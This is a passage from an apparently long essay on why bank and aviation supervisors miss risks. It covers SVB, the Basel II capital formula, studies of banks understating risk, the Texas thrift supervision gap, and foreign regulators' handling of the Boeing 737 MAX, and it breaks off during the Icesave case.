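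Better modellers would have helped with the spreadsheet. McNamara and colleagues report that the OCC increased its quantitative economists from 31 to 53 after the financial crisis. They also report that an anonymous Treasury official called the agency's modelling effort a waste of time because government modellers had less experience than the banks' modellers. Even if the official was wrong, modellers can only check what someone asks about, and the OCC had not asked.

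### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors, and quadrupled in size within a few years. Tarullo calculates from official reports that 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 percent across the industry. Uninsured depositors have good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of its deposits into long-term bonds issued or backed by the US government.

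Such bonds are very unlikely to default, but they lose value when interest rates rise. The average duration of SVB's bonds was 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point would lower their price by roughly 6 percent. A two-point rise would cost the holder of $100 billion of these bonds about $12 billion. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by 0.75 points at each of four meetings. SVB reported $15 billion of equity at the end of that year, but with its bonds valued at market prices, its equity was minus $3 billion.

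The rules let SVB leave these losses out of its regulatory capital until it sold the bonds, so its capital ratios stayed well above the minimum. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, and regulators closed it.

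The Federal Reserve, which supervised SVB, published its own review within two months and released many documents that it normally keeps secret. The reviewers counted 31 open supervisory findings at SVB when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. But Tarullo, who went through the released documents, concludes that examiners had concentrated on how SVB managed its liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand) and had paid little attention to how much liquidity it had. He found no sign that they grasped how severe the interest-rate risk was. The Fed's inspector general observed that examiners seemed reassured by the safety of government bonds and overlooked that SVB would get less cash for them after rates had risen.

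This was a failure of skill, though an introductory finance course covers the missing knowledge. Predicting how depositors would behave was harder. Tarullo notes that higher rates can benefit a bank if its depositors stay and accept low interest, and examiners may have expected that to offset some of SVB's losses. To see why it wouldn't, they needed to know that start-ups were drawing down their deposits because venture capital had become scarce, and that many of the bank's customers were in the same industry and might leave together.

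The documents also show that examiners responded weakly or not at all to clear warnings. When SVB's models gave bad results for liquidity and interest-rate risk, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its business, and the examiners did not respond quickly or firmly. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a new requirement to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress. Its managers argued that the shortfall was "operational", not "real", and supervisors apparently accepted this. A model that Fed staff ran in Washington had pointed to a possible liquidity problem, but nobody followed it up. Supervisors were planning to downgrade SVB's rating for interest-rate risk when the bank failed.

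Responsibility for the delays is less clear. The inspector general's report suggests that the agency's leaders had made formal enforcement harder to start. The Fed's own reviewers likewise blamed a shift in policy toward less assertive supervision. Michael Barr, who led that review, became the Fed's head of supervision in July 2022, so much of this criticism applied to the period before he arrived.

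SVB is strong evidence against the view that supervisors mainly need better mathematicians, but much weaker evidence against a need for skill in general. The inspector general thought the examiners assigned to SVB while it was growing lacked expertise. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) admitted that it had struggled to fill its supervisory team for Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, and that the team's skills had not kept up with the bank.

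### Judging supervisors by the banks that failed

Tarullo observes that reports on failed banks contain no information about the banks that survived because a supervisor intervened. Varma complained in *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision* that one can always criticise supervisors with hindsight, and he found little of interest in the FSA's summary. A reviewer who knows how SVB ended can pick out the warnings that mattered, but judging the examiners fairly also requires knowing how many similar warnings at other banks came to nothing. The FSA's auditors also looked at five other firms, which gave them some idea of normal practice that the single-bank reviews lack.

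Because records are missing, the published evidence often doesn't show whether supervisors lacked skill or authority. Pollock (2008), in *FSA's many failings*, reports that the FSA's auditors never fully established what had happened because staff had kept so few notes. The six official reports on the three US banks that failed in 2023 draw on far more material, yet Tarullo finds very little in them about the discussions among supervisors. It is often impossible to tell whether the SVB team lacked the skill to see the danger, or whether someone on it raised the right concern but lacked the authority to win the argument.

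Agencies also choose what to publish about themselves, and may want to protect some offices or blame others. Beim's experience with his footnote suggests this worry is realistic. The admissions that embarrass an agency's current leaders are probably the most reliable parts of these reviews.

### Tarullo's case that the failures will recur

Tarullo tries to generalise beyond individual cases by examining supervisors' incentives. He served on the Federal Reserve's Board from 2009 to 2017 and led its work on bank regulation, so he is partly criticising a system he helped to run.

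Tarullo argues that rules have limits because nobody can directly measure a bank's chance of failing the way an environmental agency can measure the smoke from a factory. Regulators set minimum levels of capital and liquidity instead, and banks can comply with these while becoming riskier. For example, the first Basel rules required no capital for promises to lend that lasted up to a year, so banks began to offer many that lasted just under a year. He thinks supervisors are there to spot such manoeuvres and restore the level of safety that regulators intended. When three of the 30 largest US banks failed within weeks of each other, mostly while complying with the rules, he took it as a sign that supervisors could not be relied on to do this.

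Tarullo thinks a lack of expertise is part of the reason. The combined assets of the five largest US bank holding companies grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, and much more of their business now involves complicated trading. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022. He considers it very unlikely that the average supervisor at a large bank could detect risks that the rules had missed.

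However, Tarullo puts more weight on incentives inside the agencies. He doubts that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job, since banks would presumably rather hire rigorous people. In his explanation, leaders who want strict supervision can't watch what every examiner does, so they issue a list of priorities, which grows as new worries arise. Examiners who spend time on an unlisted danger risk a reprimand for neglecting the list, and perhaps a humiliating refusal when they ask permission to act. A bank that hears of the refusal may stop taking them seriously. Over the years, in what he admits was an unscientific survey, Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether they fear the blame if their bank fails. They generally answered that failure was unlikely and distant, while the penalty for departing from their leaders' priorities was immediate.

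In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, regulators approve an argument because they don't want to reveal that they can't follow it. The examiners Tarullo describes might fully understand a danger and still keep quiet about it. Training would help the regulators in the model but do little for Tarullo's examiners.

Politicians add to the pressure on supervisors. In January 2006 the banking agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties objected that it would harm economic growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. Complaints to the agencies and Congress also come mostly from banks that think an examiner has demanded too much, because outsiders can rarely see when an examiner has demanded too little.

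The current leaders of the US banking agencies draw nearly the opposite lesson. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in 2025 that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks and pay less attention to process and documentation. The SVB case gives her some support, since examiners were studying the bank's procedures while its finances deteriorated. Tarullo accepts that checklists produce petty demands, but he calls the new policy badly misguided. "Process" could include checking the internal models that determine a bank's capital, and outsiders cannot tell whether examiners have stopped doing that. The disagreement is partly about what examiners would do with the time they saved. A shorter checklist would let them look for dangers that aren't on it, but they would have little reason to do so if their leaders had also made it harder to act on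 what they found.

Tarullo thinks bank supervision is usually fairly effective but prone to "periodic, sometimes spectacular, failure", and that modest reforms won't change this. The Federal Reserve already runs a better-resourced programme for the eight US banks classed as important to the global financial system. Economists and market specialists work alongside the examiners, and staff can raise half-formed worries informally. Participants told him that even this programme had become somewhat rigid, and he sees no realistic way to find enough people of that quality for thousands of other banks.

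Tarullo places most hope in artificial intelligence, though he concedes that the idea is speculative. An agency's own AI system would search confidential data for unusual patterns and add them to the examiners' agenda. Examiners would have to investigate each one and record their conclusion, and their superiors would have to record whether they approved, changed or rejected it. Career concerns would not lead the software to withhold an unwelcome warning. Tarullo adds that it would be useful for agencies to start recording superiors' decisions under the present system, so that investigators of the next failure could see whether an examiner had missed the problem or a superior had dismissed it.

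## Statistical studies of bank models and bank supervisors

Economists have used loan records and trading results, including those of banks that survived, to test whether banks report less risk when doing so lets them hold less capital, and whether they take fewer risks when supervisors watch them more closely.

### How a default estimate becomes a capital requirement

Under Basel II, a bank with an approved model for corporate loans estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula common to all banks turns that estimate into a capital requirement. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) derives the formula from a simplified bank with a very large number of small loans. In this model, a borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls too far. That value depends partly on the borrower's own luck, which averages out across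 many loans, and partly on the state of the economy, which does not. The bank must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand.

For a loan to a large company, the capital requirement K, as a share of the loan, is:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × [1 + (M − 2.5) × b] / (1 − 1.5 × b)

PD, the probability of default, is the share of similar borrowers that the bank expects to default within a year in normal conditions. LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted during a downturn. M is the loan's maturity in years. In the "foundation" version of the approach, the bank estimates only PD and uses standard values for the rest. In the "advanced" version, it also estimates LGD and the other inputs.

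The functions G and N convert probabilities into positions on a bell curve and back. G(PD) marks how far a borrower's assets must fall before it defaults, and G(0.999), about 3.09, represents a one-in-a-thousand bad year for the economy. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. The committee's rule sets R at almost exactly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), so it runs from 24 percent for the safest companies down to 12 percent for the riskiest. N then gives the default rate in that bad year, and multiplying by LGD gives the loss. The formula subtracts PD × LGD, the ordinary loss that a bank should cover from its income and provisions. The final factor raises the requirement for longer loans, using b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

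Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to large companies, with a loss given default of 45 percent and a maturity of 2.5 years. Suppose it then cuts its estimate of the probability of default from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

| | PD of 1 percent | PD of 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the economy (R) | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the terrible year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year, as a share of loans | 6.31% | 4.40% |
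| Ordinary loss to subtract | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Maturity factor | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement (K) | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (12.5 × K) | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital on €1 billion | €73.9 million | €55.7 million |

Halving a bank's estimate of the annual probability of default from 1% to 0.5% removes about a quarter of the capital required for €1 billion of loans. If the €1 billion consisted of 200 equal loans, the bank would expect two defaults a year at the higher estimate and one at the lower. A supervisor could not tell from one year's defaults which estimate was right.

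The Basel Committee chose such a demanding standard partly to leave a margin for errors in banks' own estimates. A bank whose estimates are consistently too low uses up that margin.

### Loans in Germany

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the gradual introduction of Basel II in Germany to test whether banks do this. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 applied to use internal models. These banks had to move their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, after the supervisor approved each portfolio's model, and could not choose individual loans. Between 2008 and 2012, a bank could therefore have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others, still under the standard approach, whose requirements did not, and it reported a probability of default (PD) for both.

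A probability of default (PD) describes the company, not the particular loan, so two banks that lend to the same company in the same year should report similar PDs. Behn and colleagues found that the reported PD was 22 to 29 percent lower when it affected the bank's capital. Banks short of capital also reported lower PDs than better capitalised banks for the same company in the same year.

The lower figures were also wrong. Where estimates affected capital, banks reported an average PD of 1.8 percent, but between 2.1 and 3.0 percent of borrowers defaulted each year. Where estimates did not affect capital, the same banks reported an average of 2.6 percent, and between 1.9 and 2.6 percent defaulted, so those estimates were, if anything, slightly too high. The recession can't easily explain the difference, because it affected both groups of loans.

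The errors mattered most for the loans that banks rated safest, because a small cut in the estimated probability of default reduces required capital most for those loans. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups and recalculated the required capital for each from actual defaults.

| PD reported by the bank | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, from reported PDs | The same, from actual defaults |
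|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 percent | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4 to 1.1 percent | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1 percent | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more than the rules required. About 70 percent of the shortfall came from the safest group.

It seems unlikely that banks crudely doctored the figures, because they did not cut the PDs of existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. The underestimates were worse among loans granted in the 12 months after the reform than among those granted in the 12 months before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. A fairly innocent explanation is that when several banks compete to lend to a company, the one whose model gives the lowest PD can offer the best terms and win the business, so new loans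 end up with the banks that have underestimated their risk.

Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but note that the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, even to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed a borrower was safe would have had little reason to charge it more. The interest rate data are weaker than the rest, because the credit register did not record rates and the researchers had to infer them from companies' accounts for a small subset of loans. Still, the pattern suggests that the banks knew more about the risk than they reported.

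### Other evidence of shading

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* covers one country, while *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) follows 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. All of these banks eventually won approval to use internal models. For the average bank, approval lowered risk-weighted assets from 51.5 to 48.6 percent of total assets, enough to raise its capital ratio from about 10.6 to 11.2 percent without any new capital.

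A fall of this kind proves little by itself, because the Basel Committee wanted capital requirements to be somewhat lower for banks that adopted models. Banks might also have shifted to safer loans. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the types of loan, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, but few banks reported enough detail, so the sample shrank to 148 observations. The fall persisted among weakly capitalised banks, which had the most to gain from a low figure.

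Their most striking comparison is between banks with and without approved models that later collapsed or needed a rescue. Beforehand, reported risk rose at the banks without approved models, as one would expect. It did not rise at the banks with approved models, and it fell at the weakly capitalised ones.

US regulators' data allow a closer comparison, because several banks often share one large loan and each reports its own probability of default (PD) for the borrower. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 large banks' estimates with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median and another's 69 percent above. PDs were about 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point by which a bank's capital ratio was lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap in PDs between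 weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached one percentage point.

Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates held when they followed individual banks over time, so a bank's lasting tendency to be bold and sincerely see less risk cannot explain it. The link was stronger for loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders have less information to check. The probabilities of default that weakly capitalised banks reported also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they left out of their reports.

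The comparison shows which banks' estimates are low relative to their peers', but not which estimates are right. It includes some banks still in a trial period, when their models did not yet determine their capital. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found that nine large US banks disagreed substantially about the same loans. But only a few set their PDs systematically high or low, so much of the disagreement may be noise.

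The German and American studies also disagree about which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest understatement for the safest borrowers, and attributed it to the capital formula being steep at low probabilities of default (PDs). Plosser and Santos found that weak bank capital had a larger effect on estimates for risky borrowers. They attributed this to the same formula being flat at high PDs, so that a bank has to cut its estimate further to save a given amount of capital. Because the formula's shape can be used to explain either pattern, neither finding gives that explanation much support. Some of the conflict may come from measurement, since differences in percentage points tend to be larger when the PD is large.

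### Trading losses

Loans take years to go bad, but a trading desk learns the next day whether it has lost more than its model allowed for. Losses should exceed a 99 percent value at risk on one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter, however risky the portfolio is. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these "exceptions" at large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013.

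Exceptions averaged 0.09 a quarter before the financial crisis, 1.52 in 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards, so the models were too cautious in calm markets and far too optimistic during the crisis. The overall average of 0.54 hides these errors because it is close to what an accurate model would produce. Bad models alone could explain this pattern, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase of about twice the overall average.

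They also used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year faces no penalty, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank past the threshold already faces much of the penalty, so it has less reason to avoid further exceptions. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that the quality of a bank's model would not change suddenly at the fifth exception. That is reasonable, but judging by the quarterly averages, most banks that reached five exceptions did so during the crisis, when a bank in trouble one month was likely to be in trouble the next.

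In a 2024 draft, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examine how a bank might lower its reported risk without breaking any rule. They collected banks' modelling choices by hand and found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data used. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. An examiner could find each of a bank's choices defensible and still miss that they all lower reported risk.

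### What supervisors could have noticed

In the study by Behn and colleagues, German supervisors had approved every model that determined a bank's capital, and the rules required the models to be checked against actual defaults every year. The study suggests several reasons why nobody objected. Supervisors had hundreds of models to examine and looked at them one at a time, so they had few defaults by which to judge each one. They also did not see the interest rates. The study leaves open whether supervisors were captured by the large banks or merely naive, since the evidence fits both.

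An understated PD is easier to detect with more loans. Suppose a bank reports a PD of 0.38 percent, the median in the German data, and the true figure is 0.54 percent. In a portfolio of 1,000 loans, the supervisor would expect about four defaults a year and see about five. If the bank's figure were correct and defaults were independent, six or more would still occur in nearly one year in five, so five defaults would not show that the figure was too low. With 50,000 loans from many banks, the supervisor would expect about 190 defaults and see about 270, and the error would be obvious.

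For the safest loans, a supervisor might have needed only one portfolio to detect the underestimate. Banks reported an average PD of 0.06 percent for this group, but 0.53 percent defaulted. (The Basel Committee's current minimum of 0.05 percent would hardly have helped.) Among 1,000 such loans, the reported PD implies fewer than one default a year, and the supervisor would have seen about five just by sorting the loans and counting defaults. Persuading the bank would have been harder, since it could have replied that 2009 was an unusual year.

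These calculations suggest that supervisors lacked pooled data and time at least as much as they lacked mathematical skill. Mariathasan and Merrouche's data provide some support. Reported risk fell further after approval in countries where the supervisor had more model-using banks to oversee, and less in countries with stronger rules on external audit. They interpret this as evidence that scrutiny deters manipulation, because they assume that supervisors are unlikely to know more about a bank's risks than the bank does. But scrutiny could also have worked because some supervisors found mistakes, and countries with many model-using banks differ in other ways.

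Supervisors can also choose to be lenient, which a shortage of modelling skill would not explain. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, studies how banks responded to a 2011 exercise in which the European Banking Authority pressed them to hold more capital. Many raised their regulatory capital by changing the adjustments that convert accounting equity into regulatory capital, with no matching increase in equity or reduction in risk. The practice varied greatly between countries, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated it at their own banks.

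### Whether supervisors make banks safer

Comparing closely supervised banks with others can mislead, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble. Researchers therefore need a case where supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, found one in the history of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly lent to home buyers.

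In 1983 the regional office that supervised thrifts in Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The official reason was better air connections. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move, and most of the 11 who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, regulators considered three thrifts per supervisor the normal maximum.

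Thrifts elsewhere followed the same federal rules but kept their supervisors. Compared with them, the affected thrifts increased their risky property investments by about 7 percent of assets. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger. More of them later failed, and the failures cost taxpayers more, partly because the authorities took longer to close insolvent thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche found no such pattern among similar commercial banks in the region under a different supervisor, which suggests that the Texas property boom and bust does not explain these differences.

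The office was slow to hire replacements. In 1986, the national regulator brought in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks, according to slides by Kandrac and Schlusche. An earlier version of the paper (Kandrac and Schlusche 2017) reports that the additional risk-taking stopped after these staff arrived. Risk rose when the supervisors left and stopped rising when others arrived, which is unusually strong evidence that supervision restrained it.

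The supervisors' contribution is harder to determine. In thrift oversight, examiners checked the books for technical compliance but could not demand that a thrift write down a bad loan, while supervisors judged the quality of assets and managers and pressed boards to make changes. The region lost most of its supervisors in the move. Immediate losses among examiners were smaller, but they carried out far fewer examinations until 1986. The office's president had warned before the move that supervision took skills "not routinely available in any job market". The region therefore lost staff, skill and authority at the same time. The episode is also weak evidence about the benefit of adding a few people to a team that already functions.

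*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares US banks of similar size that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each region, so a bank in a region of small banks can get more attention than a bank of the same size in a region with much larger ones. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and suffered less when their industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

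This is good evidence that ordinary differences in supervision matter, and that closer supervision need not reduce profit. But the study compares banks by how much attention they received, not by whether their examiners could understand a risk model. The extra hours might have let examiners ask more questions, or made managers more careful because they were being watched. The thrift study cannot separate these effects either, and the risk in property loans was much less mathematical than the risk in a derivatives portfolio. To isolate the effect of skill, researchers would need to compare similar banks whose supervisory teams had the same hours and powers but different training.

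### Pay and careers

Higher pay in finance makes it harder for agencies to keep trained staff. Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, found that finance workers earned about the same as similarly educated workers elsewhere until 1990. By 2006 they earned 50 percent more on average, and top executives earned 250 percent more. Greater risk to earnings explained about half of the rise in the average premium, so an agency that offered secure jobs would not have needed to match all of it. The study compared finance workers with workers in general, so it indicates the pressure on agencies but does not measure the gap between agency and industry pay.

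Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used published CVs to trace the careers of US bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs during booms. Over time, regulators also stayed in their jobs for shorter periods, especially the better educated. Both findings fit Bond and Glode's model, in which agencies lose their most skilled people when banking is most profitable.

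The same study offers less support for the idea that examiners go easy on banks in return for jobs. If they did, fewer should move to industry when enforcement is strict, but Lucca and colleagues found that more did. They suggest instead that regulatory work is a kind of schooling, and that strict enforcement raises the market value of people who understand the rules. This agrees with Tarullo's doubt that banks reward lenient examiners, but it would also give regulators who want industry jobs a reason to favour complicated rules.

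*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that after a financial firm hired a former regulator as an executive, measures of its risk fell and it did more to manage risk. The firms may have wanted expertise rather than favours, although a firm that had already decided to become more cautious might also choose to hire a former regulator. Neither study of careers measured whether the agencies became worse at reviewing models after these people left.

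## Countries that relied on another country's regulator

Boeing sold the 737 MAX around the world, so several aviation authorities had to judge the same aircraft. Before the first crash, the FAA missed the danger in the flight control software that later figured in both accidents. None of the other authorities caught it either, although some of their staff asked good questions. If one had caught it, that would be strong evidence for a second review.

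### How one country accepts another's certificate

An airliner needs approval in every country whose airlines fly it. The authority in the manufacturer's country certifies the design, and the others "validate" it. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Incidents* (2021), a validating authority reviews the first authority's decisions and checks that the aircraft meets its own country's rules. Agreements between pairs of countries set how closely the validating authority examines the design. Countries make these agreements on the assumption that both authorities reach an equivalent level of safety, so the second can leave much of the technical work to the first.

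The *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes how the agency validated the FAA's certification of the aircraft. Its team concentrated on novel features that had been pointed out to it, new compliance problems and differences between European and US rules. It closely examined the new engines and the electronically controlled spoilers on the wings, for example, but not MCAS, the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in both crashes after a false reading from a single sensor. Nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to EASA as novel or critical. EASA validated the aircraft in March 2017, the same month that the FAA certified it.

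A chief engineer at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney Canada told Canadian MPs that a validating authority in this position is looking for "a needle in a haystack". That difficulty comes from a lack of information, but EASA also missed problems in areas it had chosen to examine. Its first review covered the wiring rules and how pilots would handle unreliable airspeed readings. After the crashes, EASA found that the airspeed procedure gave crews too much to do and that some wiring to the movable tail surface broke the separation rules.

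### What Canada and Brazil asked

Transport Canada asked about MCAS during its validation of the 737 MAX in 2016. David Turnbull, its director of aircraft certification, maintained that approval was the right decision given the information provided. He also said that poor communication between Boeing and the FAA about what MCAS did had affected the Canadian review.

Canadian test pilots flew the aircraft on 9 November 2016 and raised two other problems. They thought the technique Boeing and the FAA used in stall tests went against US standards. Then, during a rapid descent, the automatic flight controls unexpectedly raised the nose, and the aircraft began to climb away from the altitude the pilots had selected. Boeing replied that it had designed the aircraft to do this. Transport Canada wondered whether the nose might also drop unexpectedly during a climb. It worried that the feature would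 surprise crews when they were already busy, and did not think training was an appropriate remedy.

Canadian Manufacturing's *Government raises new questions about approval of Boeing 737 Max* linked the pilots' questions to MCAS. The two papers that set out these problems concerned features other than MCAS, but both accidents can fairly be described as a flight control system surprising an overloaded crew. A short test programme had therefore found the kind of problem involved in the accidents.

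Transport Canada sent both papers to the FAA and approved the aircraft in June 2017 without resolving either. It had the expertise to raise the questions and the legal power to withhold approval until they were answered. Each paper explained that Boeing wanted approval that month to meet its delivery commitments to Canadian airlines, and that Transport Canada would return to the question when it validated the next variant. Officials told MPs that such papers are routine, that delivery dates only help them set priorities, and that they would have withheld approval over a serious safety risk. They may well be right about these two papers, but a manufacturer has little reason to answer quickly if it knows approval will come first.

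Brazil's authority, ANAC, stated in March 2019 that its evaluation of the aircraft, published in January 2018, had identified differences from earlier 737s and required pilots to be trained on MCAS. This supports the reports that Brazil had listed MCAS among the things pilots should know about. However, ANAC made the statement just after the second crash, when it had an interest in looking vigilant. The 2021 edition of its *Operational Evaluation Report* was revised after the crashes, so it cannot be used to confirm what the original required.

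Even by its own account, ANAC asked for training and did not challenge the design. Its request also seems to have had little effect outside Brazil. Canada belongs to a joint certification group with Brazil, the EU and the United States, yet a vice-president of the Canadian airline WestJet called it "unusual" that the training materials had left out MCAS.

### Who grounded the aircraft, and when

After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual so that pilots would know how to respond, and EASA adopted the order the same day. Transport Canada required pilots to memorise all five steps for stopping an unwanted movement of the tail surface, while the FAA required only two. It worked this out with three airlines within two weeks, so a small authority can add a requirement of its own quickly and with little effort.

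No country grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash. An FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without changes to MCAS or other measures. According to a Canadian House of Commons committee, Transport Canada received the findings but did not request the detailed analysis until after the second crash.

That crash happened on 10 March 2019. China's regulator told its airlines to stop flying the aircraft on 11 March, and EASA suspended flights in Europe on 12 March. Canada, Brazil and the United States followed on 13 March, with Canada acting several hours before the FAA. EASA acted on technical evidence that the two accidents had similar causes. Canada waited for satellite tracking data, which showed that the second aircraft, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, had followed a path similar to that of the first, flown by the Indonesian airline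 Lion Air.

A regulator did not need to understand the flight control computer to see this resemblance. The FAA knew the aircraft best and acted last of the five, so expertise evidently did not decide the order. The other authorities also had less to lose from a ban, because Boeing is an American manufacturer. A foreign regulator's main advantage in an emergency therefore seems to be its freedom to act, though the foreign regulators all needed a second crash before they used it.

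### Separate reviews before the aircraft flew again

EASA then stopped relying on the FAA for the 737 MAX. AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019) reports that EASA insisted on certifying all of Boeing's design changes itself. It also demanded a broader review of safety-critical systems that the agreement with the United States had left to the FAA. Patrick Ky, EASA's executive director, admitted that this demand was "not very popular with our American colleagues".

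EASA's review of the Boeing 737 MAX took more than 20 months. It set 70 test points for flights and simulator sessions, and audited both Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer. When EASA let the aircraft return in January 2021, it added its own restrictions. It banned a type of approach that requires very precise navigation, because Boeing had not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect it. It also raised the minimum height for autopilot use, because it assumed that pilots need one second rather than half a second to recognise a failure.

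EASA concluded that the weaknesses in Boeing's methods went beyond MCAS. It reviewed hazard assessments for six systems and found no unsafe condition, but the quality of the assessments led it to question whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. EASA was reporting on its own review and wanted to reassure passengers, but the extra restrictions are concrete, and they came from repeating work that the first validation had taken on trust.

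Boeing also agreed to improve the readings from the sensors that had given MCAS false data. Fortune (2020) described the solution as a software-based "synthetic sensor" that would take 20 to 24 months to develop. EASA accepted that the aircraft could fly safely in the meantime, but required the synthetic sensor on the larger MAX 10 from the start of production and on the other versions later.

Canada pressed for simulator training, which Boeing had resisted until early 2020, and for flight tests with MCAS switched off. Canada lifted its ban on the 737 MAX a week before EASA did. Brazil had cleared the aircraft two months earlier. Its regulator, ANAC, had about 20 engineers and pilots on the project and adopted the FAA's conditions, according to AVweb's *Brazil Clears 737 MAX For Flight*. ANAC's specialists worked on the review with the other authorities, so the shared conditions don't show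 that Brazil merely copied the FAA.

Before the crashes, EASA had been reducing its involvement in aircraft that the FAA approved. The National reported that Ky told the European Parliament in early 2021 that "we have stopped this trend" and that EASA would also look more closely at Canadian and Brazilian designs. According to Travel Weekly, he said Boeing's new 777X had also raised questions about EASA's relationship with the FAA. In a later interview with Aviation Week, he said EASA, Boeing and the FAA agreed on what remained to be done. Canadian officials also promised more involvement in FAA-certified aircraft.

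These pledges are weaker evidence than a foreign authority forcing a change to a later Boeing design. Foreign regulators can still legally make their own judgement. The FAA's approval of the MAX 7 in August 2026 does not by itself permit European airlines to fly it, and EASA was already conducting its own review of the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by January 2021. But the original MAX also had a European review, so how thorough these reviews are matters more than whether they take place.

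### Home and host supervisors

Banking has a similar division of labour. A bank has a home supervisor in the country where its parent company is based and a host supervisor in each other country where it does business. The host's powers depend largely on whether the bank operates there through a subsidiary or a branch. The host supervises a subsidiary, which is a separate company with its own capital. In the European single market, the home supervisor is mainly responsible for a branch because it is part of the parent.

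Whether a bank operates abroad through a branch or a subsidiary also determines who approves its internal models. A branch has no separate capital requirement, so the home supervisor's approval covers it. For subsidiaries, EU rules adopted in 2006 gave the home and host supervisors six months to reach a joint decision on a group's model. If they failed to agree, the home supervisor decided for all of them, so a host could have to accept a model that its own examiners had doubts about.

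Iceland is outside the EU but takes part in the single market. In October 2006 the Icelandic bank Landsbanki began offering British savers high-interest internet accounts called Icesave. The Icelandic Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010) explains that Landsbanki used a branch so that it could move the deposits more easily to the rest of the group. British rules would have limited such transfers from a subsidiary. Iceland's supervisor, the FME, was responsible for the branch, which held about £3.6 billion in Icesave deposits by June 2008.

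Britain's FSA was supposed to oversee the branch's liquidity, which directly affected whether savers could get their money back. But it had granted Landsbanki a concession, valid until 2011, that left liquidity to the parent bank under the supervision of Iceland's FME.

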